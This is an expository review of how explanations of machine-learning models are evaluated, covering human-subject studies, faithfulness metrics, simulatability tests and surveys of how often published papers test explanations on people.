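# Human-subject studies, faithfulness metrics and causal interventions as tests of AI explanations

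## Two ways to judge an explanation of an AI model

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to account for what machine-learning models do. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers, often billions of them, that nobody can read as reasons. An explanation is anything offered as an account of why a model gave an output or how it computes, such as a heatmap over a photograph, a sentence or a diagram of internal parts. Researchers disagree about what would show that an explanation works. Those in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, usually give people the explanation and measure whether it helps them predict, decide or find errors. Those in machine-learning interpretability usually compare the explanation with the model.

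### The husky and the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate the difference with a small experiment. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier's output was "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

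The explanation came from LIME, a method introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random selections of patches greyed out. It records the classifier's output for each copy, then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches are visible, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each patch's weight in the sum is its score. LIME is therefore a feature attribution method, meaning that it scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers often draw such scores as a heatmap, but Ribeiro and colleagues showed only the top-scoring patches and greyed out the rest. For a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, the visible patches were snow. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) later reused the husky task with heatmaps.

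One way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps people. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, ten photographs of wolves and huskies with a classifier's outputs. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25.

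The other way is to ask whether the explanation is true of the model, meaning whether the output really depended on the highlighted patches. The students' answers cannot settle that. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that "snow" was correct because they had built the flaw in and had observed the classifier on the 60 extra photographs, but in ordinary use nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. If a fake method had highlighted the background of every photograph, whatever the classifier, the students would presumably have named snow just as readily, and they would have been right. Given the same fake for a sound classifier, they would presumably have named snow again and rejected a good model. No comparison group saw such a fake. The same students also answered before and after seeing the explanations, so some of the shift may come from looking at the pictures twice. The experiment is decent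 evidence that highlighting the snow gets people to notice it, but weaker evidence that LIME correctly identifies what a classifier relies on.

The paper, one of the field's founding works, also tests LIME against the model, under a separate heading and with no people involved. Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers of book and DVD reviews that were simple enough to read directly, and limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of those words.

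### The 2017 taxonomy

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) tried to bring some order to these tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and then optimised within that class.

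Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in ...". This definition requires an explanation to be understandable to a person, but not to match the model's computation. Their case for explanations also rests on human judgment. They argue that people need explanations when a problem cannot be fully specified in formal terms, for example because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down a notion of fairness in full. Someone then has to inspect the system's reasons and judge them. They see no need for an explanation when errors have small consequences or long use has already established that a system works (their examples include sorting mail by postal code).

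The taxonomy that they built on this definition has three levels, which run from the most specific and expensive test to the cheapest.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether the explanation helps them identify errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. When the whole task takes too long, experts can do part of it, which also makes more people willing to participate. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. One of their examples is a homework-hint system, which its makers should judge by students' later test scores. This kind of evaluation requires experts' time and careful experimental design, but it tests the objective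 that the system exists to serve, and they note that it is already normal practice in the HCI community. For the snow classifier, if it were deployed, rangers might use it to sort photographs from a forest camera while the researcher counts the huskies they log as wolves.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Laypeople can take part, so studies can be larger and cheaper. The researcher doesn't measure the end goal, so success on the task must depend on the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a few such tasks. In binary force choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. For the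 husky labelled a wolf, a good answer is to remove the snow. Their worked example comes from topic models, programs that group the words of a document collection into themes. The researcher adds a word that doesn't belong to a group, and people try to spot it. The husky experiment also fits roughly at this level because its participants did an artificial task, though they were not laypeople.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher takes a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and computes a score. This saves time and money and avoids the need for ethics board approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate for classes of model that earlier work has validated, for instance with human-grounded experiments. They also allow it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.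 Both of their examples rely on earlier experiments with people. A researcher may show that a model already proven to be interpretable now predicts more accurately, which "assumes that someone has run human experiments" on that class of model. Or a researcher may show that a new method gives sparser results than its rivals, which assumes that someone has run such experiments on sparsity.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted research to connect the levels, and listed the connections as open problems: which proxies suit which real applications, what a simplified task must preserve from the real one, and which factors a good proxy should capture. They imagined a large matrix with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a decision tree with a depth of less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. With enough cells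 filled, a standard factorisation could find hidden dimensions along which tasks or methods resemble each other, as recommender systems do with viewers and films. Researchers could then use those dimensions to predict which method would suit a new task.

Filling a single cell requires an experiment in a real application, which they admitted would be expensive. As a cheaper start, they proposed factors that researchers could isolate in human-grounded experiments. Some concern the task, such as the user's time and expertise, and whether the question is about one decision or the model in general. Others concern the explanation, such as how many units it contains and whether these are raw inputs or ideas already familiar to the user. Until such links existed, a paper's claim had to match its test. A paper that claims to help in an application needs an experiment in that application or on a closely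 related human task, while one that only improves how a model class is optimised can use functional metrics.

### Tests with no people in them

Interpretability researchers now rely on tests that don't fit this scheme well. A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output falls. If a heatmap ranks the snow highest but greying it out doesn't change the score for "wolf", something is wrong with the heatmap.

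Other tests change a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the pixels and the output. Researchers use these tests to check claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. In the snow classifier, it might run from units that respond to pale areas low in the frame to the "wolf" output. To check such a claim, researchers use activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of the model with those from another. *MechRL* (2026) states the usual standard, which is that a circuit is faithful if patching the rest of the model barely changes the prediction.

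Neither test requires human participants, so surveys tend to place both under the third level, functionally-grounded evaluation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts a metric as functionally-grounded if it needs no human feedback and measures formal properties of the explanation method. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review devoted to this level, recommends it because it provides objective numbers without human experiments. *SIDU-TXT* (2024) classifies deletion tests on text as functionally-grounded evaluation and describes them as measures of faithfulness. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) go furthest in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, where they redefine functionally-grounded evaluation as checking how well the explanation reflects the model.

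Deletion tests fit the label "no humans", but not the reasoning behind it, which treats such measures as proxies for human understanding. The number of patches a heatmap highlights is a proxy in the 2017 sense. Three patches are probably easier to take in than thirty, and an experiment could confirm it. But three random patches score as well as three patches of snow, because the count involves no comparison with the model. A deletion test would normally detect the random patches, but it gives no credit for being easy to read. Experiments with people would also affect the two measures differently. If people learned no more from sparse heatmaps than from crowded ones, sparsity would no longer be justified as a proxy. If people learned nothing from heatmaps with high deletion scores, the scores would still show how far the output falls when the patches are removed, because they were never a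 proxy for understanding.

Some later authors have noticed that the category fits poorly, but they disagree on how to fix it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) treats understandability to people as orthogonal to faithfulness and sets understandability aside. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that functionally-grounded tests can't easily support claims about faithfulness, and that human tests such as forward simulation are more likely to capture it. This view has some merit, since a person who predicts the model well from an explanation alone has probably learned something true about it. But it seems too harsh on deletion tests, which do query the model. Much of the disagreement with Madsen and colleagues is about what "functionally-grounded" covers. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, avoids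 the problem by scoring faithfulness, causal validity and human interpretability separately. It measures human interpretability in part as the difference between how accurately people predict the model with the explanation and without it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms for distinguishing these two ways to judge an explanation come largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models, but they are now used well beyond that field. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Both words were already in use, but the paper showed how often researchers conflated the two concepts.

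Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with a second component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a sentence to justify each output. The sentences will sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to what the model computed. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

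The snow classifier shows why how sensible an explanation looks is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. Most people would find a heatmap centred on the husky's muzzle and ears sensible, but it would be false. The true heatmap covers the ground and misses the dog, so a viewer who expects a good explanation to pick out the animal may blame the explanation method for a fault in the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement altogether.

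Researchers have no record of a model's "true reasoning process" to check an explanation against, so in practice they have tested for consequences that they think faithfulness should have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they report without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions must be unfaithful. The second is that, within a single model, similar decisions on similar inputs should get similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. A heatmap can be faithful only if this third assumption holds, and deletion tests are based on it.

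The assumption about pairs of models looks doubtful when explanations concern internal workings. Two classifiers could agree on every photograph even if one measures brightness at the bottom of the frame and the other computes the same answer in more steps, so explanations of their circuits ought to differ.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, which might vary between tasks or kinds of input. In the husky case, "snow" is only an approximation. The classifier also output "wolf" when the bottom of the picture had a light background, so a student who had learned to look for snow could still mispredict its output for a husky on pale sand. The evaluators accepted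 "snow", "background" or anything equivalent from the students, which was reasonable for their purpose but would be imprecise as a description of the model.

Researchers still have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is a shared requirement that leaves several choices open, including exactly what claim about the model an explanation represents and which altered inputs should count as a test of that claim.

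### Faithful and useless, unfaithful and helpful

Faithfulness is also separate from utility, the measured gain in a person's performance when the explanation is available. An explanation can be perfectly faithful and have no utility, as in Colin and colleagues' extreme example of a complete list of the model's parameters. Ribeiro and colleagues built their snow classifier from the early layers of Inception, a pre-trained image network, and a logistic regression. The list for this classifier would contain every number in those layers and the regression's coefficients. Those numbers encode the dependence on snow, but no reader would find it. Circuits have the same problem. *MechRL* counts roughly 32,000 connections between components in GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, and a "circuit" that kept all of them would be perfectly faithful.

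Less extreme explanations can also fail to be useful. A heatmap that highlights the bottom of a picture may lead someone to conclude that the classifier responds to paws, because the heatmap marks only a place and the viewer has to work out what in it matters. An explanation may also tell people something they already know. Twelve of the 27 students had named snow or the background before they saw any explanation. LIME apparently made them more certain, but a count of students who mention snow would not show this. Utility therefore depends on the person and the task as well as on the explanation. *XALIGN* (2026) concludes that faithfulness is necessary but does not guarantee that people can act on an explanation.

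An explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, but users would still do better with them, because they would accept outputs with sensible-looking heatmaps and doubt the rest.

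The same trick works with the photographs. A heatmap could highlight the animal's face whenever the classifier is right and a random patch of sky whenever it is wrong. In the ten photographs the students saw, this would flag the husky on snow and the wolf without snow. Anyone who learned to distrust the sky could label all ten correctly, but would also wrongly believe that the classifier recognises wolves by their faces.

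## What published papers offer as evidence

Several groups have counted which tests researchers run on explanations. The share of papers that tested an explanation on people ranges from under 1 per cent to about a fifth across these counts, and is higher in cancer imaging. Most of that spread comes from which papers each group counted and what it accepted as a test.

### How many papers involve people

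The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large bibliographic database. The search matched papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI" (for explainable AI), or a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". It found 18,254 papers from the last decade, including preprints but excluding review articles, workshop papers and papers not in English. A second search kept only the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of these by hand. They set 16 aside as off topic and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237 (54 per cent). Those 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

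Suh had expected 30 or 40 per cent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works. But 0.7 per cent is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The team read only the 253 papers that passed the second search, and the other 18,001 count as having no human study whether they had one or not. The second search required "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". Because the list omits "study" and "participants", an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 60 participants", a very ordinary description of such an experiment, would not match. The search would also miss a paper that mentions its experiment only in the body of the text. The librarian, Nora Smith, told the laboratory that "you get one hit" with a documented search, whereas people usually repeat a literature search until it works.

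The first search was probably too broad, because policy papers with no explanation to test also use the phrase "transparent AI". Suh and colleagues concede that some scientists use explanations to make discoveries in their own subject, which experts can check directly, but they expect such papers to be a small minority. They add that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the figure would still be only 7 per cent.

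Other searches have turned up more user studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Seidel and colleagues, 2022) analysed 97 papers with user studies from just five years, while Suh's team found 128 in a decade. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) assembled 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team. If all 607 belonged to the pool of 18,254, they would make up 3.3 per cent of it. The two collections don't cover the same papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the real share is several times 0.7 per cent and still small. The share is larger among papers from leading AI conferences. Suh's team cites an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, who examined 300 such papers and found that about one in five evaluated explanations with users.

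### How many papers test the explanation against the model

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position* (a different paper from Pičulin's, despite the title), counted both kinds of test in papers from the leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023–2024, though their breakdown also includes ICLR 2025. They first searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" or the related nouns. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then selected the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Averaged over the conferences, 56 per cent of papers claimed to have run experiments on the faithfulness of their explanations, and 11 per cent claimed a user study with real people. The rate for faithfulness experiments ranged from 49 per cent at NeurIPS 2023 to 63 per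 cent at ICLR 2024, while the rate for user studies was between 9 and 11 per cent at every conference.

To check the language model, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with it on 22 of them (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. The 25 checks were also spread over 20 different questions, so the one about user studies was perhaps checked once or not at all. Errors matter most when the thing being counted is rare. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in one paper out of ten, nearly all of the 11 per cent would be error, though I would be surprised by that.

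A user study is easy to recognise in a paper because it has participants and a procedure, but it is harder to judge whether an experiment tests faithfulness.

The questions were about what papers claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they did not use the language model to judge whether a test was sound. They also note that the usual tests of faithfulness can disagree, so the 56 per cent covers a mixture of tests.

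These averages don't show how many papers included both a faithfulness test and a user study. At least 33 per cent claimed neither, since 56 and 11 add up to only 67. Some of those papers offered other evidence, because 76 per cent of the whole sample claimed to show a practical benefit, such as debugging a model or exposing a misleading cue like the snow behind the wolves. In others, a faithfulness test may have seemed unnecessary, because half of the sample was primarily about models designed to be interpretable, where the model itself is meant to be the explanation.

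The team applied the same questions to much smaller samples from neighbouring fields and found higher rates of user studies, 19 per cent at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2025 and 20 per cent at the language-processing conference ACL 2025. Faithfulness tests were about as common in these samples as in the main one. The team did not count papers from human-computer interaction venues, where they say user studies are more common.

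### What researchers and practitioners say they do

Moshkovitz's team also surveyed people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The team analysed 34 responses, after excluding nine from people who had used only inherently interpretable models. About 71 per cent of the 34 respondents worked in academia, so the findings apply more to researchers than to companies.

Respondents could choose more than one answer when asked how they had evaluated the correctness of the explanations. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks suited to the problem, and 12 had used a quantitative metric. Only four (11.8 per cent) had run a user study. Eight (23.5 per cent) had not evaluated correctness at all. Five of these eight expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their expectations, and the other three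 weren't sure.

Comparison with expert knowledge, the most common check, is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, since a dog expert might well reject an accurate heatmap of the snow classifier. The five respondents who relied on their own expectations made much the same judgement less formally. Fifteen respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. There were only 34 respondents, so each answer shifts a percentage by about three points, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond.

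### How good the user studies are

Suh and colleagues accepted 128 papers as having a human study, but the studies were not always good. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many recruited college students, even though the intended users of such tools are often doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. When experts did take part, there were sometimes only two or three. Many papers only asked people whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. These questions measure plausibility at best. They can't establish utility because they don't test how well anyone performs a task.

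Pičulin's team examined their 607 papers for such weaknesses. They report that most of the user studies lacked a comparison with a baseline, placebo explanations, a discussion of limitations or the means to reproduce them. Most were also far removed from real users and applications. The team concludes that the field needs better user studies and less reliance on functional evaluation.

A baseline shows how well people do without the new explanation. If doctors catch 80 per cent of a model's errors both with and without a heatmap, the heatmap hasn't helped them catch errors. A placebo, or control explanation, is an uninformative explanation that a comparison group sees instead of the real one, such as a heatmap with highlights in random places. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that a group with no explanation is too easy to beat, because almost any explanation that isn't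 obviously false will satisfy users more than none. It also cites early research in which empty explanations satisfied users about as well as informative ones. The husky experiment would also fall short of this standard.

### Cancer imaging

Cancer imaging studies that check their AI explanations most often rely on the judgement of clinicians or other users, and rarely on metrics. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, found through PubMed and Scopus, on AI systems that read radiological images such as CT scans and mammograms. It excludes studies that mention explainability only in passing. Of the 371, 178 (48 per cent) reported no validation of their explanations. Of the 193 that reported some, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 mixed several approaches, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 relied on clinical knowledge,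 with a little overlap between the categories.

Some of the 74 mixed studies may have included a metric, but even if all of them did, only 84 of the 371 studies (23 per cent) would have used one. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of medical imaging more broadly, similarly reports that 92 per cent of its studies had no formal metric for evaluating explanations.

Many of the explanations in the cancer studies were heatmaps or similar overlays, and a radiologist can quickly see whether a heatmap covers the tumour. This check is useful because it can expose a model that responds to a scanner's label in the corner of the image. But a heatmap can cover the tumour without being faithful, and a doctor's approval of it isn't evidence that doctors diagnose better with it. Fotopoulos's team based their categories on what the studies reported, so the "expert or user-based" category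 may include studies without controlled experiments.

The figures are worse under stricter definitions of evaluation. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites Mohamed and colleagues' review of 69 cancer studies, which found that 83 per cent excluded clinicians and 87 per cent lacked a rigorous assessment of the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also finds too little clinician-centred assessment, and a moderate or high risk of bias in the vast majority of studies.

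### Why the percentages differ

The percentage of papers that test explanations on people depends heavily on the denominator. Suh's team could report either 54 per cent or 0.7 per cent from the same 128 papers, depending on whether they divided by the papers that mentioned testing people or by all papers with "explainable AI" in the abstract. The 11 per cent figure for machine-learning conferences uses a denominator between these two, because a language model had already removed papers that were not mainly about explanations. Pičulin's collection has no such percentage because it includes only papers with user studies.

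With the same questions and language model, the rate of user studies was nearly twice as high at CVPR and ACL as at the three machine-learning conferences.

The reviews also differed in what they accepted as a test. Suh's scorers required an experiment with people and rejected papers that only compared explanations with existing human labels. Moshkovitz's language model accepted a claim alone. In the cancer review, an expert's opinion of the explanation could be enough. A study in which two radiologists looked over and approved some heatmaps might therefore count as validated in one review and as lacking rigorous assessment in another.

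Some conclusions hold despite these differences. At the three machine-learning conferences, papers that claimed a faithfulness test outnumbered those with a user study by about five to one, and at CVPR and ACL by about three to one. Errors by the language model are unlikely to account for this. If it was wrong on 12 per cent of papers for each question, always in the direction that exaggerates the gap, the true figures would be 44 per cent for faithfulness tests and 23 per cent for user studies. In cancer imaging, human evaluation was more common than metrics. There, 104 studies relied on experts or users alone, while at most 84 used any metric, even on a generous reading of the mixed studies. At least a third of the machine-learning papers claimed neither a faithfulness test nor a user study, and nearly half of the cancer studies reported no check of any kind on their explanations.

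## Experiments in which people predict the model

Many of the user studies in those reviews only asked people whether an explanation made sense to them. A simulation test measures how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs, a property called simulatability. Rong and colleagues describe simulation tests as one of the most prominent ways to test what people understand about a model, rather than what they believe they understand.

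### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two forms of the test in 2017. Hase and Bansal (2020) developed them into detailed procedures in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

In their forward simulation test, a participant studies 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output but no explanation. The participant then puts the examples away and predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, the participant studies the same examples with explanations and predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again. The score is the second accuracy minus the first. Someone who gets 20 of 32 right before the explanations and 24 afterwards has gained 12.5 percentage points. Other researchers compare the accuracy of separate groups, one with explanations and one without. Colin and colleagues' study of heatmaps is also a forward simulation test.

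In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predicts the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, the participant also gets an explanation of the original output. For the snow classifier, the input might be a husky on snow that the classifier labelled a wolf, and the edited version might show the same husky on grass. A heatmap over the snow should lead people to predict "husky". Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted participants to come up with the edit themselves, but Hase and Bansal supplied it because that is easier on a large scale.

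Participants have to predict the model's output even when it is wrong. For the husky on snow, they should answer "wolf". Someone who answers "husky" can identify the dog but doesn't know how the classifier behaves. This is hard to detect when the model is accurate, because its output is usually the correct label. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who ignores it and labels everything correctly will score 90 per cent. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong about half of them, and edits so that the output changed half the time. A person who labels everything correctly then scores 50 per cent, no better than chance.

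### What can inflate the score

An explanation can reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME's display, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it beside a test input can read off the output. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing. In their own tests, Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining only the learning examples or, in the counterfactual test, only the original input. Written explanations are especially risky because a justification usually reveals the verdict it justifies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes this risk and uses only explanations that mark parts of the input.

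Experimenters can show an explanation at test time without leaking the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people jagged curves with one stretch highlighted. A simulated AI put a curve in class A if a certain stretch contained a peak and in class B if it contained a valley. The highlight showed people where to look, but they still had to work out which feature determined the class.

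Prior knowledge can also be mistaken for understanding, even after balancing, because a participant may happen to make the same mistakes as the model. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a language model replaces the human participant, which is much cheaper. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave the language model only a description of the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the other model's behaviour. On several datasets it still predicted more than 70 per cent of the other model's outputs. Half of all the outputs were errors, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the language model had to reproduce at least two-fifths of the errors.

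An earlier protocol from the same group tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the stand-in would need the explanations. Poché and colleagues then added a worthless explanation that gave only the real name of each class, and it beat every genuine method. Hiding the names had dealt with prior knowledge but rewarded explanations that leaked the names. They now recommend including a worthless explanation like this one as a check. Baer's curves avoid both problems because nobody has prior knowledge of them.

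People also improve with practice. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain in the second round to the explanations, but by then their participants had studied the examples twice and were answering the same questions again. No group repeated both rounds without explanations. Practice probably had little effect, because several methods produced changes close to zero, but separate groups would have shown whether it did.

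Anything extra on the screen may also make people slow down and look harder, so even an empty explanation could raise the score. To rule this out, researchers need to give the comparison group a control explanation, so that it also has something to study. Rong and colleagues advise researchers to include a group with no explanation, and to add random explanations when comparing methods. In Baer's experiment, every group saw similar-looking heatmaps that differed only in how much of the highlight covered the right stretch, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the differences between groups. But no group went without heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

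### Five methods for text and tables

Hase and Bansal used these procedures on two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests in total, with 2,166 responses.

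Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights for words or fields. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same. The decision boundary method listed edits that would flip the output, and the prototype method showed a similar case that the model had learned to compare inputs with. The fifth kind combined the other four. Before seeing the explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63 per cent of outputs for reviews and 71 per cent for income. The table shows the change in accuracy afterwards, in percentage points. Its columns group the same responses in two ways, by test and by whether they concerned reviews or income.

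| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the changes for LIME on income records and for prototypes in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Even these two results are not very secure, since about one comparison in twenty will pass the usual threshold by luck. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may help by a useful amount that the study was too small to detect. The study does show that we can't assume an explanation method makes a model predictable just because it looks informative.

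In one of the failures, the model had rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave that single word as the condition for the output. The edited sentence had "teary" instead. Anchor's rule covered only sentences that contained "bittersweet", so it was no help with the edited one. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

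*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four much larger experiments with 3,800 people in total. The experiments tested whether seeing how a model works helps people predict its output and use it.

The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum that estimated the prices of New York apartments. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw a black box. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

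The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction for each of 12 more. They then saw the actual prediction and estimated what the apartment had sold for. The simulation error was |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at it.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, because they could work out the answer with a multiplication and a few additions. The eight-feature model was harder to predict with its weights visible than either black box, so showing the weights helped only when the model had few features.

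Predicting the model better did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the transparent two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although on average they would have done better by copying it. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because each bathroom added $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. Yet people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people with a black box did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

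Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People may also have kept their own estimates too close to the guess they had just made of the model's prediction. Those with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed too low a prediction. This mistake may have helped them by pulling their own estimates towards a more sensible price.

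The later experiments suggest that distraction is at least part of the cause. In the third, with 1,000 people, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, left out the guesses about the model, and the disadvantage returned, so those guesses can't be the whole explanation. It essentially disappeared again when a message warned people about the unusual layout.

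In a pilot for the third experiment, participants priced each apartment just before and just after seeing the model's prediction. Those with the transparent two-feature model soon made first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments. Since the first estimates were meant to serve as a baseline, the team then collected all of them before introducing the model.

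These results concern laypeople and one simple formula. Transparency may be more useful to someone who is looking for flaws and has the time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, read the model's weights to design the three-bathroom apartment.

### Explanations written by language models

These experiments used small classifiers and a weighted sum. Language models now write explanations of their own answers, and recent studies have tested whether these explanations help people predict what the model will do next.

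Explanations so far seem to help people predict a model's answers only slightly. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help, but a gain of two percentage points is weak evidence, especially since the volunteers were making each prediction for the second time. Some explanations also misled people. One participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one, reasoning that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

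The result depended on how the follow-up questions were made. Accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up added background facts to the original question, but changed by between minus two and plus one points when a language model wrote the follow-up freely. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look helpful or useless by choosing different kinds of follow-up question.

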